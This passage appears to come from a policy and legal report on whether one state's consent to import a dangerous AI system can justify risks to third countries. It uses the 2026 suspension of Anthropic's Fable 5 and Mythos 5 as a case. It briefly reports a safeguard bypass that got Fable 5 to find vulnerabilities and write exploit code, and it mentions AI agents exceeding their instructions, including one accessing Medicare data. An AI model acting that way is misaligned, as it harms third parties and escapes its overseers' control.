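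One proposed remedy is for each decision-maker to allow for the unilateralist's curse. Before agreeing, B would ask what it should believe if every other government had looked at the system and refused. In one version of the model, two people should each go ahead only if they estimate a benefit greater than about half a typical error, and four people only if they estimate one greater than a full typical error. B would at least need to know who else had refused. That seems feasible, since the Rotterdam Convention's secretariat already circulates each country's answers on chemicals. But the remedy relies on B wanting to do what is best for the world, so it would not stop a government that correctly judges the system too risky for the world and accepts it anyway.

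Some critics think the curse is overrated. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that reformers and scientists who defied their contemporaries have done far more good than harm, and that a general rule of deferring to others would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may support the critics, but reply that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons, so that a bias toward acting alone offset their obedience. The essay makes an exception for fields that call for particular caution, such as weapons technology, though it says that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor there. Powerful AI could be another such field, and an importing government does not act purely out of altruism.

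The risks add up if many governments accept such systems. Suppose the world's population were divided into 800 countries the size of B, each importing its own system on the terms in the first example. Each country would gain by its own count. But if each import added a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the total chance would be about 7.7 percent. Each person would receive a benefit of $2,000 and bear a risk valued at about $384,000. The total would be much smaller if most of the danger came with the first system and later copies added little.

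### The June 2026 order

When a US export control order led Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos-class models, governments that wanted access back had to explain why. Their explanations are a rough test of what importers take into account.

Anthropic had released the models on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts top-tier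 AI access after US foreigner ban* that earlier US export controls on AI had mainly covered chips and other hardware.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Officials feared that hostile actors could do the same. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. It said that governments should be able to block unsafe systems, but through a transparent legal process, and that the government had not followed one.

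Foreign governments had little leverage. The British prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU, which had been close to obtaining Mythos for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, held its own talks with Washington. The Next Web lists ENISA among the organizations that the order cut off, but in Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, an ENISA official confirmed after Anthropic's offer that the agency did not yet have active access. ENISA therefore probably lost the prospect of access rather than access itself. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a few early testers, including the companies Dragos and Cisco, kept a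 preview version of Mythos.

The United States relaxed the order in stages, letting Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies on June 26 and lifting the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and it had promised US officials earlier access to future models for testing. Mythos 5 took longer to reach Europe. ENISA had access by September 10, though not to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine.

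### What the governments asked for

The public complaints were about dependence. On June 14 a European Commission spokesperson said the Commission was examining the consequences for European users and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. The spokesperson called the episode another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026). Commentators in India drew a similar lesson about relying on foreign suppliers.

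*The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collected many blunter reactions from national politicians. British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticized Britain's approach for putting safety ahead of competitive AI capacity. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said that the most capable models now help decide "who wins and who loses in warfare".

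No government seeking access publicly raised the risk to third states. Narayan's remark even points to a benefit that would come partly at other countries' expense. European officials came closest to showing concern for outsiders before the order, when they were negotiating with Anthropic over a framework for "secure access", as Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* describes it. Security at ENISA would protect people elsewhere by making theft or misuse less likely. But according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the talks also covered how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems, which is a concern about Europe's own safety.

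The exporting state seems to have looked after its own interests too. Its order separated users by nationality, although an American can misuse a model against people in C as easily as a foreigner can. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic said it hoped its new arrangements could become a template for global coordination, but it made its commitments to the US government and to other companies.

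All this fits the model, but it is weak evidence that importers knowingly accepted a danger to others. Governments may have raised other countries' safety in private, and reporters were mostly asking about sovereignty. Governments may also have thought the added risk was negligible. Anthropic hosted both AI models and could watch for misuse, and it had said publicly that Fable 5's safeguards reduced its risks to the level of models already in use. A government that believed this would have had no reason to mention danger to third states. The episode shows which arguments importers readily made under pressure, but not what they would have said about a system they considered dangerous to the world.

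In this case, the exporting government was refusing rather than pushing a hazard on an importer, and its allies had become so dependent that they were asking it to relent. Such dependence could also lead a government to accept terms it dislikes, which raises the separate legal question of when pressure invalidates consent.

### Could access make other countries safer?

Supporters of access can reasonably reply that p in the model may be negative. According to heise online, Anthropic shared Mythos so that defenders could secure critical software before similar abilities became widespread. If an agency in B finds a flaw in a widely used program and the developer repairs it, users in C are safer too, so the externality is positive. Because B counts only its own share of the added safety, it may import too little or spend too long negotiating. On this view, the months that ENISA waited for Mythos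 5 harmed people outside Europe as well.

The argument that giving B access makes the world safer is most convincing when a cybersecurity agency uses a hosted model and reports what it finds. It is much less convincing when B receives a copy of the weights, which attackers there could use undetected. Even where access does make the world safer, B's consent does not show this, because B has little reason to investigate whether the system helps or harms C.

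Other countries can also benefit while the danger stays the same. A new drug developed in B can treat patients in C, and Roussel and colleagues allow for such spillovers in their model, where even the country that loses the race may gain from the winner's technology. Whether these benefits are enough to offset the risk depends on p. If p is 1 in a million, the rest of the world would need to gain about $20 billion for the first example to break even, which is quite possible for a major medical advance. If p is 1 in 10,000, it would need to gain almost $4 trillion, or nearly $500 for every person outside B.

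The remaining reply applies the argument about marginal risk to imports. If B can get an equally dangerous system elsewhere, p is close to zero. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese developer, on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. The models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and all of them could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. If those results are right, cutting off Fable 5 did little to stop foreign users from getting that ability. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check.

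A good substitute reduces the added benefit of an import as well as the added danger. If B can get nearly the same system from someone else, this one isn't worth $20 billion to it. Supporters who count only the risk the system adds must also count only the benefit it adds. The argument from substitutes also fails for abilities that have none. For example, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model.

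Where substitutes do exist, exporters in A and D can each argue that B would otherwise buy from the other. Both may be right that refusing alone would change little, even if C would be much safer if both refused.

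## What can a consenting state waive under international law?

International lawyers agree that by consenting to import a dangerous AI system, B gives up some of its own right to complain about the consequences but can't give up C's. They are less sure what C may complain about, because no treaty sets out what A and B owe to third states when they trade in AI. C has to rely on general rules that grew out of disputes over smelter fumes, rivers and warships.

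The general rule on consent comes from the articles on state responsibility, adopted in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts that codifies international law. The articles cover what follows when a state breaks an international obligation. They are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as statements of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states.

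### Consent covers one state's complaint

Under Article 20, a state's valid consent to another state's act removes the wrongfulness of the act "in relation to" the consenting state, provided the act stays within the limits of the consent. Governments routinely consent to the entry of foreign aircraft, investigators and troops, whose presence would otherwise be unlawful. The rule against entry stays in force, and the consent sets it aside only for that occasion.

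Consent covers only conduct within its limits. The Commission explains that permission for commercial flights does not cover planes carrying soldiers. By the same reasoning, if B lets a company in A run a hosted model for B's hospitals, A's intelligence agency may not use the connection to read B's official mail. Breaking a side condition is less serious, because it leaves the consent in place. A visiting army that fails to pay its agreed rent commits a wrong, but it does not become an army of occupation. Likewise, if A promised B monthly safety reports and sent none, B's consent to the supply itself would probably still stand.

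If an act needs the consent of several states, one state's consent does not excuse the act towards the others. The Commission's example is the customs union that Germany and Austria planned in 1931. After the First World War, Germany had promised all the parties to the Treaty of Versailles to respect Austria's independence, and Austria had promised the parties to the Treaty of Saint-Germain to maintain it. Both governments wanted the union, but neither could release the other from a promise made to other countries. The Permanent Court of International Justice advised by eight votes to seven that the plan was incompatible with Austria's commitments.

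The example helps C only partly, because the countries that objected in 1931 had treaties to rely on. If A, B and C had all joined a treaty against supplying AI models that help people make biological weapons, A could not use B's consent to receive such a model as a defense against a claim by C. Without such a treaty, C must find some other obligation that A or B owes it.

A and B can't remove C's rights by agreement between themselves. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. If the supply agreement makes B solely responsible for damage abroad, A can ask B to reimburse it, but C can still bring its claim against A. A and B could also give C a right, for instance by promising to warn it of accidents. Under the convention, C is presumed to accept such a right unless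 it indicates otherwise, but it must accept an obligation expressly and in writing. Likewise, if C and fifty other states concluded a treaty banning such transfers, it would not bind A or B unless they joined.

### When is consent invalid?

Article 20 applies only to valid consent, and a state that relies on consent as a defense has to prove it. The consenting state must have agreed freely and clearly. The Commission does not allow anyone to presume consent on the ground that a government would have agreed if asked. (The Rotterdam procedure lets some shipments proceed when an importing state fails to answer, but its parties accepted that rule in advance.)

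The official who consents must also have the authority to do so, and the level of authority required depends on the subject. The Commission contrasts consent to a search of an embassy with consent to a foreign military base. A health ministry could presumably accept an AI tool for reading X-rays, while a system that runs part of the country's air defenses would need approval from higher in the government. A regional government may have no power to consent at all, an issue that arose when Belgium sent troops to the Congo in 1960.

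Error, fraud, corruption and coercion can each invalidate consent, and the Commission looks to the law of treaties for guidance. Under the Vienna Convention, a state can invoke an error only if it concerns a fact or situation that the state assumed to exist and that was an essential basis of its consent. B would have a good case that its consent was invalid if A's officials hid a failed safety test, but a much weaker one if it believed experts who were too optimistic, since it knew it was relying on an estimate.

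A strong need for the technology does not by itself make consent invalid. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. During negotiations in the late 1960s, a group of mostly developing countries wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure too. They settled for a separate declaration, which condemns such pressure but does not make the resulting treaty void. If Britain had accepted harsh American terms in June 2026 to regain access to Anthropic's models, its dependence on the models would therefore probably not have released it from the deal.

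B would have a better argument if A had threatened something unlawful, such as shutting down hospital software that A had promised by treaty to maintain. Even then, a court might well hold B to the agreement because the pressure would be economic. The developing countries had a fair point, since a government that can't run its hospitals without a supplier is hardly free to refuse that supplier's terms. But a rule that voided every agreement between unequal partners would void most agreements, and it would make sellers reluctant to deal with the countries that need the technology most.

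The rules on validity do little to help C, because they protect the state whose consent was defective. The Vienna Convention leaves it to that state to invoke error, fraud or corruption, and an importer that is happy with its purchase has no reason to do so.

No state can waive peremptory norms, such as the prohibitions of genocide, aggression and torture, so B can't validly agree to let A commit genocide on its territory. But supplying a risky AI system doesn't in itself break any of these norms. The Commission notes that people can't waive their rights under human rights treaties, although their free consent may affect how those rights apply. It would be odd if their government could waive the same rights for them by signing a supply contract.

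### The importer as state of origin

C has a stronger argument based on what B does after consenting. In 2001, the Commission adopted a second set of articles, on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. Most of the duties in them fall on the state of origin, the state in whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, the risky activity takes place. If B receives the model's weights and runs them in its own data center, B is the state of origin.

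So B's agreement to the import adds to its obligations towards C. Suppose B's science ministry wants to run the model as an agent that plans and orders laboratory experiments. Article 6 obliges B to require official authorization before the work starts, and again before any major change, such as giving the agent control of more equipment. Article 7 requires B to base the authorization on an assessment of possible harm in other countries. This goes further than the Cartagena Protocol, which obliges B to act on its risk assessment only to prevent harm within its own territory.

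If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm to C, Article 8 requires B to notify C and send it the technical information behind the finding. B must then wait up to six months for C's response before deciding. Either state can ask for consultations, and both must conduct them in good faith.

C can also start the process itself under Article 11. If C has reasonable grounds to think it is at risk, it can ask B for a notification, and B must give documented reasons if it refuses. If C is not satisfied with those reasons, the two states must consult promptly. During the consultations, C can ask B to introduce feasible precautions and, where appropriate, to suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

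C can't forbid the activity, though. If the talks fail, B may go ahead as long as it takes C's interests into account. The Commission deliberately gave exposed states no veto, because hazardous activities are often important to a country's economy and an exposed state might block every solution in bad faith. A tribunal had warned of this in the 1957 Lake Lanoux case, a dispute between France and Spain over shared waters.

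B and C are supposed to seek a fair balance of interests. Relevant factors include how important the activity is to B, whether B could replace it with something safer, and what standards C applies at home. If C lets its own companies run similar agents with few checks, it will struggle to demand strict checks from B. B may also withhold information that is vital to its national security or that would reveal industrial secrets. This exception leaves a large gap for AI, because companies and governments can often use one of these grounds to keep a model's weaknesses secret.

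The procedure is better suited to a risk between two neighbors than to a risk to the whole world. If the system endangered every state, B would have to notify nearly 200 governments and consult any that asked.

It is also not binding as a treaty. The Commission recommended that governments negotiate one based on its draft, but the United Nations General Assembly only "took note" of the articles. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, a UN web page last updated in July 2015, lists no treaty based on them. B could therefore ignore the six-month wait unless C showed that the wait had become customary law, which is doubtful. C has a stronger case on the basic duties to prevent harm, assess risks and consult, because the world court has recognized them independently of the articles.

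### How careful must a government be?

The International Court of Justice set out the duty of prevention at length in its advisory opinion on climate change of July 23, 2025. The opinion itself is not binding on states, but it explains how the Court understands rules that bind them.

The duty is one of due diligence. A state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent significant environmental harm to others, including passing and enforcing suitable laws, but it does not have to succeed. If B licenses the system carefully and supervises it properly, and an accident still harms C, B has not broken this duty.

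The care a state must take increases with both the probability and the severity of the harm. The Commission defines the relevant risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm, which matters for AI because people worry most about outcomes that are unlikely but enormous. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a global catastrophe could well qualify. A state can't avoid this duty by underestimating the danger, since the Commission's test is what a properly informed observer knew or should have known.

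A state also may not wait for proof of a risk before acting. The Court held that precaution is part of due diligence and that a state breaches its duty if it disregards plausible indications of a risk. But the Court called the standard for climate change "stringent" after finding that the risk was indisputably established, and the risk of an AI catastrophe is not. C can fairly argue that B must investigate the danger and take reasonable precautions, but it can't simply apply the stringent climate standard to AI.

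The Court also expects more of states with greater capacity. A poor country that lacks the means to obtain and act on scientific information may not be in breach if it fails to take precautions. This weakens C's position against many importers, because B may run the system but have no one able to test it. A, where the developer is based, has the experts and the money.

Two other findings help C. The Court found that the duty of prevention applies to global, cumulative processes such as climate change, rejecting some governments' argument that it covered only direct harm across a border. It also explained that a state can't avoid responsibility because private companies caused the emissions. Although the companies' conduct is not the state's own, the state is responsible for failing to regulate them. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer in A or a hospital in B.

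The Court also found that states owe their climate duties to the international community as a whole, according to *A landmark climate verdict*, a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. B can't waive a duty of that kind, and even a state that has suffered no particular damage can demand that a breach stop. It is less clear what that state can do if the demand fails. In 2001 the Commission found no clearly recognized right for such states to retaliate by suspending their own obligations. The Court's finding concerns the climate, which all states share, and extending it to AI would take a further ruling.

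### What does the exporter owe?

The *Alabama* arbitration of 1872 is a closer precedent for the exporter. During the American Civil War, a private British shipyard built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy, which used it to capture or sink dozens of Northern merchant ships. In this report's terms, Britain was the exporting state, the Confederacy was the willing importer, and the United States was the injured third party. The tribunal, which met in Geneva, ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million for failing to stop the *Alabama* and other ships.

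Britain and the United States disagreed about how much diligence Britain had owed. According to the International Law Commission, Britain proposed the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs, while the United States wanted care in proportion to what was at stake. The tribunal leaned towards the American view and criticized Britain for overlooking a neutral state's obligation to amend inadequate laws. By that reasoning, A could not excuse itself by saying that its export law covers chips but not model weights.

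The case is a limited precedent because it concerned the duties of neutral states in wartime, and because Britain and the United States had agreed by treaty on the rules the tribunal should apply. It does not establish that a state is responsible for every dangerous product its companies sell.

A's position under the prevention articles depends on how the company supplies the system. If the company hosts the model on machines in A, then A is a state of origin, because part of the activity takes place there. B may be one too, since the people instructing the model are in B. The Commission provides that states with concurrent jurisdiction must comply with the articles individually and, where appropriate, jointly, so neither state can just refer C to the other.

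If the company hands over the weights, the risky activity moves to B, and A can argue that its part ended with delivery. C can reply by citing the climate opinion, under which a state may break its obligations by failing to take appropriate action on the production of fossil fuels as well as their burning, including through the exploration licenses and subsidies it grants. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion*, likewise includes action on fossil fuels among states' duties to mitigate climate change. If a government must consider what happens after it licenses an oil field, C can argue that A must consider what happens after it licenses the export of a powerful model.

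The analogy is reasonable but imperfect, because burning oil always releases carbon dioxide, whereas most people who use an AI model harm nobody. The damage from a single export is therefore much harder for A to foresee, so a court might require A only to check the buyer's security and the likely uses.

A could also be responsible for helping B break international law. Under Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, A must know the circumstances of the wrongful act, and the act must be one that would also be wrongful if A committed it. The Commission's commentary adds that A must intend to facilitate the act. If A supplies a model to B's armed forces so that they can use it to unlawfully shut down C's power grid, A meets these conditions, even if B consented to the supply or asked for it.

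Article 16 applies only to accomplices, so it does not cover an ordinary sale, in which A knows that someone might misuse the system but does not know of any particular wrong and has no wish to assist one. Article 16 also requires a breach by B. If criminals in B carry out the attack and B's government did everything it reasonably could to stop them, B has not breached its duty of prevention. C would therefore have to rely on the duty of due diligence against a careless exporter.

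### Where the rules fit AI badly

The prevention articles apply only to activities that risk causing harm through their "physical consequences". The Commission added this condition mainly to exclude harm from economic and social policies. The danger must also arise from the nature of the activity. In the Commission's example of a weapons store, the articles cover the danger that the explosives will go off by accident, but not the danger that someone will use the weapons in a war, because storing weapons does not entail using them.

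On this test, deliberate misuse of an AI system, including by a thief, looks like using the weapons. An agent that exceeds its instructions looks more like the accidental explosion, since the danger comes from how the system works. But its effects may not be physical. When an OpenAI agent gained access to data through Australia's Medicare portal, the known effects were on information, and it is uncertain whether such effects count. If an agent cut the power to a hospital, the effects would more clearly count. If B's purchase led its rival to rush an unsafe system into service, the resulting harm would almost certainly fall outside the articles.

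C can partly avoid this problem by relying on an older rule. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the Court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. This rule does not require physical consequences, but C would have to show that B knew of the attack or at least had good reason to know. Governments have also been cautious about applying the rule to computer attacks. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN listed a version of it as a voluntary norm.

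Causation is a further difficulty for C, but mainly if it seeks compensation. The Court distinguished a breach of an obligation from the duty to pay for damage. C does not need to show damage to establish a breach, so it could complain that B had failed to assess the risk even if no damage had yet occurred. To obtain compensation, C would have to prove a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its loss.

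A state is not excused because other states contributed to the same loss, and the injured state can claim against each one separately. For climate change, scientists can estimate every country's share of emissions, but nothing comparable exists for AI. After an attack on a hospital, C may never learn which model the attackers used or which country supplied it, especially if the attackers ran their own copy of the weights. Even if C finds out, A can reply that the attackers would otherwise have used a different model.

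No international court has applied these rules to AI. C might also struggle to find a court to hear its claim. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, so A can usually avoid a case there by refusing.

### A duty to regulate catastrophic risk

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. If they are right, A and B would each have to control dangerous AI on their territory, whatever they had agreed with each other, and C would not need to show that a particular sale broke a particular rule.

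Druzin and colleagues begin with the precautionary principle, which they contend has become a general principle of international law. Under the version that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio Summit, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Governments first applied the principle to the environment and have since extended it to food safety, chemicals and biotechnology.

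Under the right to life in human rights law, governments must not kill people arbitrarily and must protect people from threats to their lives. This duty can cover threats that do not come from a person. The European Court of Human Rights has applied it to natural disasters, and also to a reservoir and a waste site close to people's homes. The duty can also cover threats that are not imminent. In a case against Australia, the UN Human Rights Committee considered dangers from rising seas that were 10 to 15 years away.

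To cover people in C, Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2017 opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad caused by activities that originate in its territory. They conclude that a state must assess the risks of AI and set rules for licensing, operation, security and supervision. Human rights law does not bind companies directly, but the state must control private developers as well as its own agencies.

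Under this route, victims in C need not persuade their government to sue, because several human rights bodies accept complaints from individuals. The argument also avoids the test of physical consequences. The Court's climate opinion supports one step of the argument, at least for environmental harm, because it treated precaution as part of due diligence.

The first step is the most open to challenge because, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, the status of the precautionary principle is disputed. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as general or customary law, and some scholars apply it only to the environment. A weaker reading of the principle permits governments to restrict a product but does not require them to. That reading would help A defend a restriction on AI products against a trade complaint, but it would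 not help C if A did not want to restrict them.

The human rights cases do not establish the conclusion either. The Human Rights Committee expressly endorsed precaution in the context of environmental damage. The reservoir and the waste site were known local hazards, and the victims lived under the government they were suing. Those rulings can be extended to an uncertain danger from a new technology only by analogy. Courts also disagree about victims abroad. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear a climate complaint by six young people in Portugal against more than 30 other countries, because the six were not within those countries' jurisdiction. A victim in C would face the same objection in that court.

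Critics such as the legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, also argue that regulating AI for existential risk would sacrifice certain benefits to prevent a speculative harm. Druzin and colleagues reply that the test in international law is whether a precaution is cost-effective, which is different from weighing all its costs against all its benefits. They add that Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety where a catastrophe is possible but its probability can't be estimated. This is a good answer to the claim that governments should do nothing until the evidence is conclusive, but it doesn't establish how much they should do, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work.

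They would like to require developers to prove that their products are safe before selling them. They concede that this idea lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a 2010 case about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay. Without such a reversal, the duty they describe requires a state to regulate with care. A could satisfy it by testing the system, licensing the export and insisting on good security in B, and then let the sale go ahead over C's objections.

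## Can one party's consent morally justify a risk to others?

If A's company sells the system to B over C's objections, the sale may wrong people in C even if no court would rule against it, because the two governments accepted a danger that falls partly on people they never asked. Moral philosophers have studied this problem mostly through other examples, such as pollution, traffic and medical experiments. Few of them think an agreement between two parties settles what those parties owe to anyone else, but they disagree about what would settle it.

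### Giving up one's own claim

In morality, much as under Article 20 in international law, consent releases someone from a duty to the person who consents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes one person as consenting to another's doing something to her, under a certain description. A patient who agrees to an appendix operation gives up her claim that the surgeon not cut her open for that purpose. Her consent doesn't permit him to take a kidney as well, or to operate on another patient.

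Doody's *Chance, consent, and COVID-19* treats exposure to danger in the same way. If people have a right that others not subject them to a significant risk of grievous harm, each person can waive that right, but only for herself. During the pandemic, an opponent of lockdowns could argue that everyone in a crowded bar had accepted the risk of infection, so no one there wronged anyone else there. Doody replies that in any realistic case there will be third parties who have not waived the right. The drinkers go on to share buses and kitchens with other people. When B's government signs for the system, it is like the drinkers, and people in C are like a roommate who stayed home.

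B could answer that people in C lose nothing unless the harm occurs. Smith's *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition* describes a man who plays Russian roulette on someone who is asleep. The chamber is empty and the sleeper never finds out, so he suffers no injury or fear. But the man still seems to have violated the sleeper's rights, and a passer-by could rightly have used force to stop him.

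It is harder to say which risks violate rights. Making toast carries a tiny risk of a fire that kills a neighbor, but people have no right that their neighbors not make toast. A rule that people have a right only against risks above a certain size would allow toast, but it may also allow too much. If the man picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, the chance of death may be below any sensible threshold, but it is still wrong for him to play the game for fun.

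Smith proposes considering how abnormal a harm would be as well as how probable it is. If a toaster kills a neighbor, it has probably malfunctioned, while a loaded gun that fires is working normally. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign computer to finish its task is arguably more like the gun. After the incidents of 2026, an importer could hardly call such a break-in abnormal. A global catastrophe would be far more abnormal, so C's claim against that risk has to rest mainly on how great the harm would be.

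### Authority to decide and reasons to give

Geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change, could affect everyone, as could a powerful AI system. In *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2015), Wong separates two things that people want from consent. Consent might make a decision legitimate, so that those exposed to its effects have sufficient reason to accept it as made with proper authority. It might also justify the risk to each individual who bears it. Wong treats the first as mainly political and the second as mainly moral.

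Whether someone has the authority to approve an import is a separate question from whether its risks are justified to the people who bear them. Suppose B's parliament debates the import openly and approves it by a large majority. The decision then has a good claim to authority within B, but a patient whose hospital will depend on the system can still ask why she should bear the danger. If instead a general who has seized power in B imports a translation program that endangers nobody, he has no authority to decide, but nobody can complain of the risk.

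People in C can raise both objections, because they had no part in choosing B's government and nobody has given them a reason to accept the danger. Paying each of them might give them that reason, but it would not give B authority to decide on their behalf. Even if a fair worldwide vote supplied the authority, it might leave some people in danger with nothing in return.

### Asking everyone

The most direct remedy would be to ask everyone at risk for permission. Wong calls this explicit consent and finds it hard to apply to a global technology. Nobody can consult billions of people one by one, or consult future generations at all. Consent must also be informed and voluntary, and it is doubtful whether anyone can give informed consent to a danger that experts do not understand, or voluntary consent to one that nobody can escape.

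Even if someone could ask everyone, a single refusal would stop the activity. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), saw that a ban on every action that might violate someone's rights would leave little freedom. Sven Ove Hansson made a similar objection in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, adds that such vetoes can conflict. Driving slightly raises the risk to pedestrians, while staying in an apartment slightly raises the chance that the floor will collapse onto the neighbor downstairs. If a pedestrian and the neighbor both object, the person has no permissible option left.

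An import could produce the same conflict. Suppose B's cybersecurity agency wants to import the system to repair software that hospitals everywhere use. C might object to the import because of the danger, while another country might object to a refusal because its hospitals would stay exposed. C has the better claim if, as many people believe, creating a danger is worse than failing to remove one. But a strict veto would also let one person among eight billion block a system that posed hardly any danger and saved many lives.

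In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) proposes a weaker right not to be exposed to a risk of relevant harm without sufficient reasons. People also have a right, within limits, to do things that put others at some risk. Steigleder decides which right prevails by considering what each side would lose under a general rule. A general ban on driving would restrict freedom too much. A general permission to import systems with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone would sacrifice too much safety, and people in B can live freely without such a system. B would therefore need to give C a sufficient reason.

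Some writers on geoengineering would replace unanimity with a fair procedure. The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith argues that large representative samples of the world's people could in principle authorize a project. *The Space to Think is Not a Luxury*, from the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, rejects universal consent as a condition and calls for a credible process that grows more demanding as the stakes rise. Either approach could make a decision more legitimate, but it would not give the people who were outvoted a reason to accept the danger, so the risk would still have to be justified to each individual.

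### Consent that nobody gave

If B can't ask everyone, it might claim that people in C have consented without saying so. Wong describes implied consent, which an observer infers from what people do or fail to do. Someone who takes a dangerous job for higher pay has arguably accepted the danger, if she knew about it and could have worked elsewhere.

David Hume explained in 1748 why this kind of inference fails when people cannot leave. Philosophers had argued that anyone who stays in a country consents to its government. Hume compared such a person to a man who is carried onto a ship while he sleeps. The man does not freely accept the captain's authority by staying aboard, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea. People in C could reduce their exposure to cyberattacks by giving up the internet, though doing so would be a huge hardship, but they can't move beyond the reach of an engineered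 pandemic. B can't infer much about their consent from their use of AI either, since a woman in C who asks a chatbot for recipes has not agreed to let B run an agent that could attack her bank.

B might instead argue that people in C would agree if they thought about it properly. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) begins with a case where this kind of argument seems to work. An unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion to live. Doctors usually need consent for one, but they may go ahead here because she would surely have agreed.

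Enoch sets out two standard objections to relying on hypothetical consent. The first is that it cannot substitute for actual consent, just as nobody should get a medal because she would have won the race under other conditions. The second is that it seems to add nothing to the justification. The patient would consent because she wants to live and has people and projects she cares about, and those facts already give the doctors reason to treat her. If her hypothetical consent makes the treatment permissible, and those facts explain why she would consent, then those facts make it permissible.

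Enoch answers that people want two things from autonomy. They want what happens to them to fit their deepest commitments, which he calls nonalienation, and they want the final say, which he calls sovereignty. Hypothetical consent can help with nonalienation but can't provide sovereignty, because the person hasn't actually made the decision.

The transfusion is therefore a poor model for C. Doctors rely on what the patient would have said because she is unconscious, but adults in C are conscious and have a government that can speak for them. Guessing their answer instead of asking takes the decision away from them. They also have many different commitments, so no single guess could fit them all. B would do better to state the reasons it thinks ought to persuade them. Those reasons might be excellent if the system were the only way to stop an approaching plague, but a $20 billion benefit to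 people in B gives people in C no reason to accept the risk.

### Paying for the risk

Nozick considered whether people may impose risks on others if they compensate the victims. B might similarly promise to pay for any damage abroad. Such a promise has some value if the system causes occasional accidents, but much less if it causes a catastrophe.

If each of the world's 8 billion people faced a separate 1 in 10,000 risk of death, about 800,000 would die, and the survivors could pay the families of the dead. If instead there were a 1 in 10,000 risk that everyone would die together, B would most likely owe nothing. If everyone did die, nobody would be left to pay or be paid, so the promise would cost B nothing in either case. Even a catastrophe that killed 1 percent of the world's people would cause a loss of $400 trillion at $5 million a life, several times what the world produces in a year.

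B could instead pay people in advance for bearing the risk. At the same $5 million a life, it would owe each person in the world $500, far more in total than it expects to gain. If the risk were 1 in 10 million, it would owe them 50 cents each, about $4 billion in total, and could pay everyone and keep most of its gain. So a duty to pay in advance would at least make B's government count the losses it now ignores.

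Doody doubts that such payments are practical, because hardly anyone can identify and repay all the people their everyday actions put at risk. But governments could distribute the money for B, and such imports would be rare enough to make this feasible. Nozick raised a more basic objection. If B pays exactly enough to offset the risk, people in C end up no better off than before, while B keeps the whole surplus. In a real negotiation, people in C could have asked for a share of the surplus or refused the deal, and some would not accept any price for a danger to their children.

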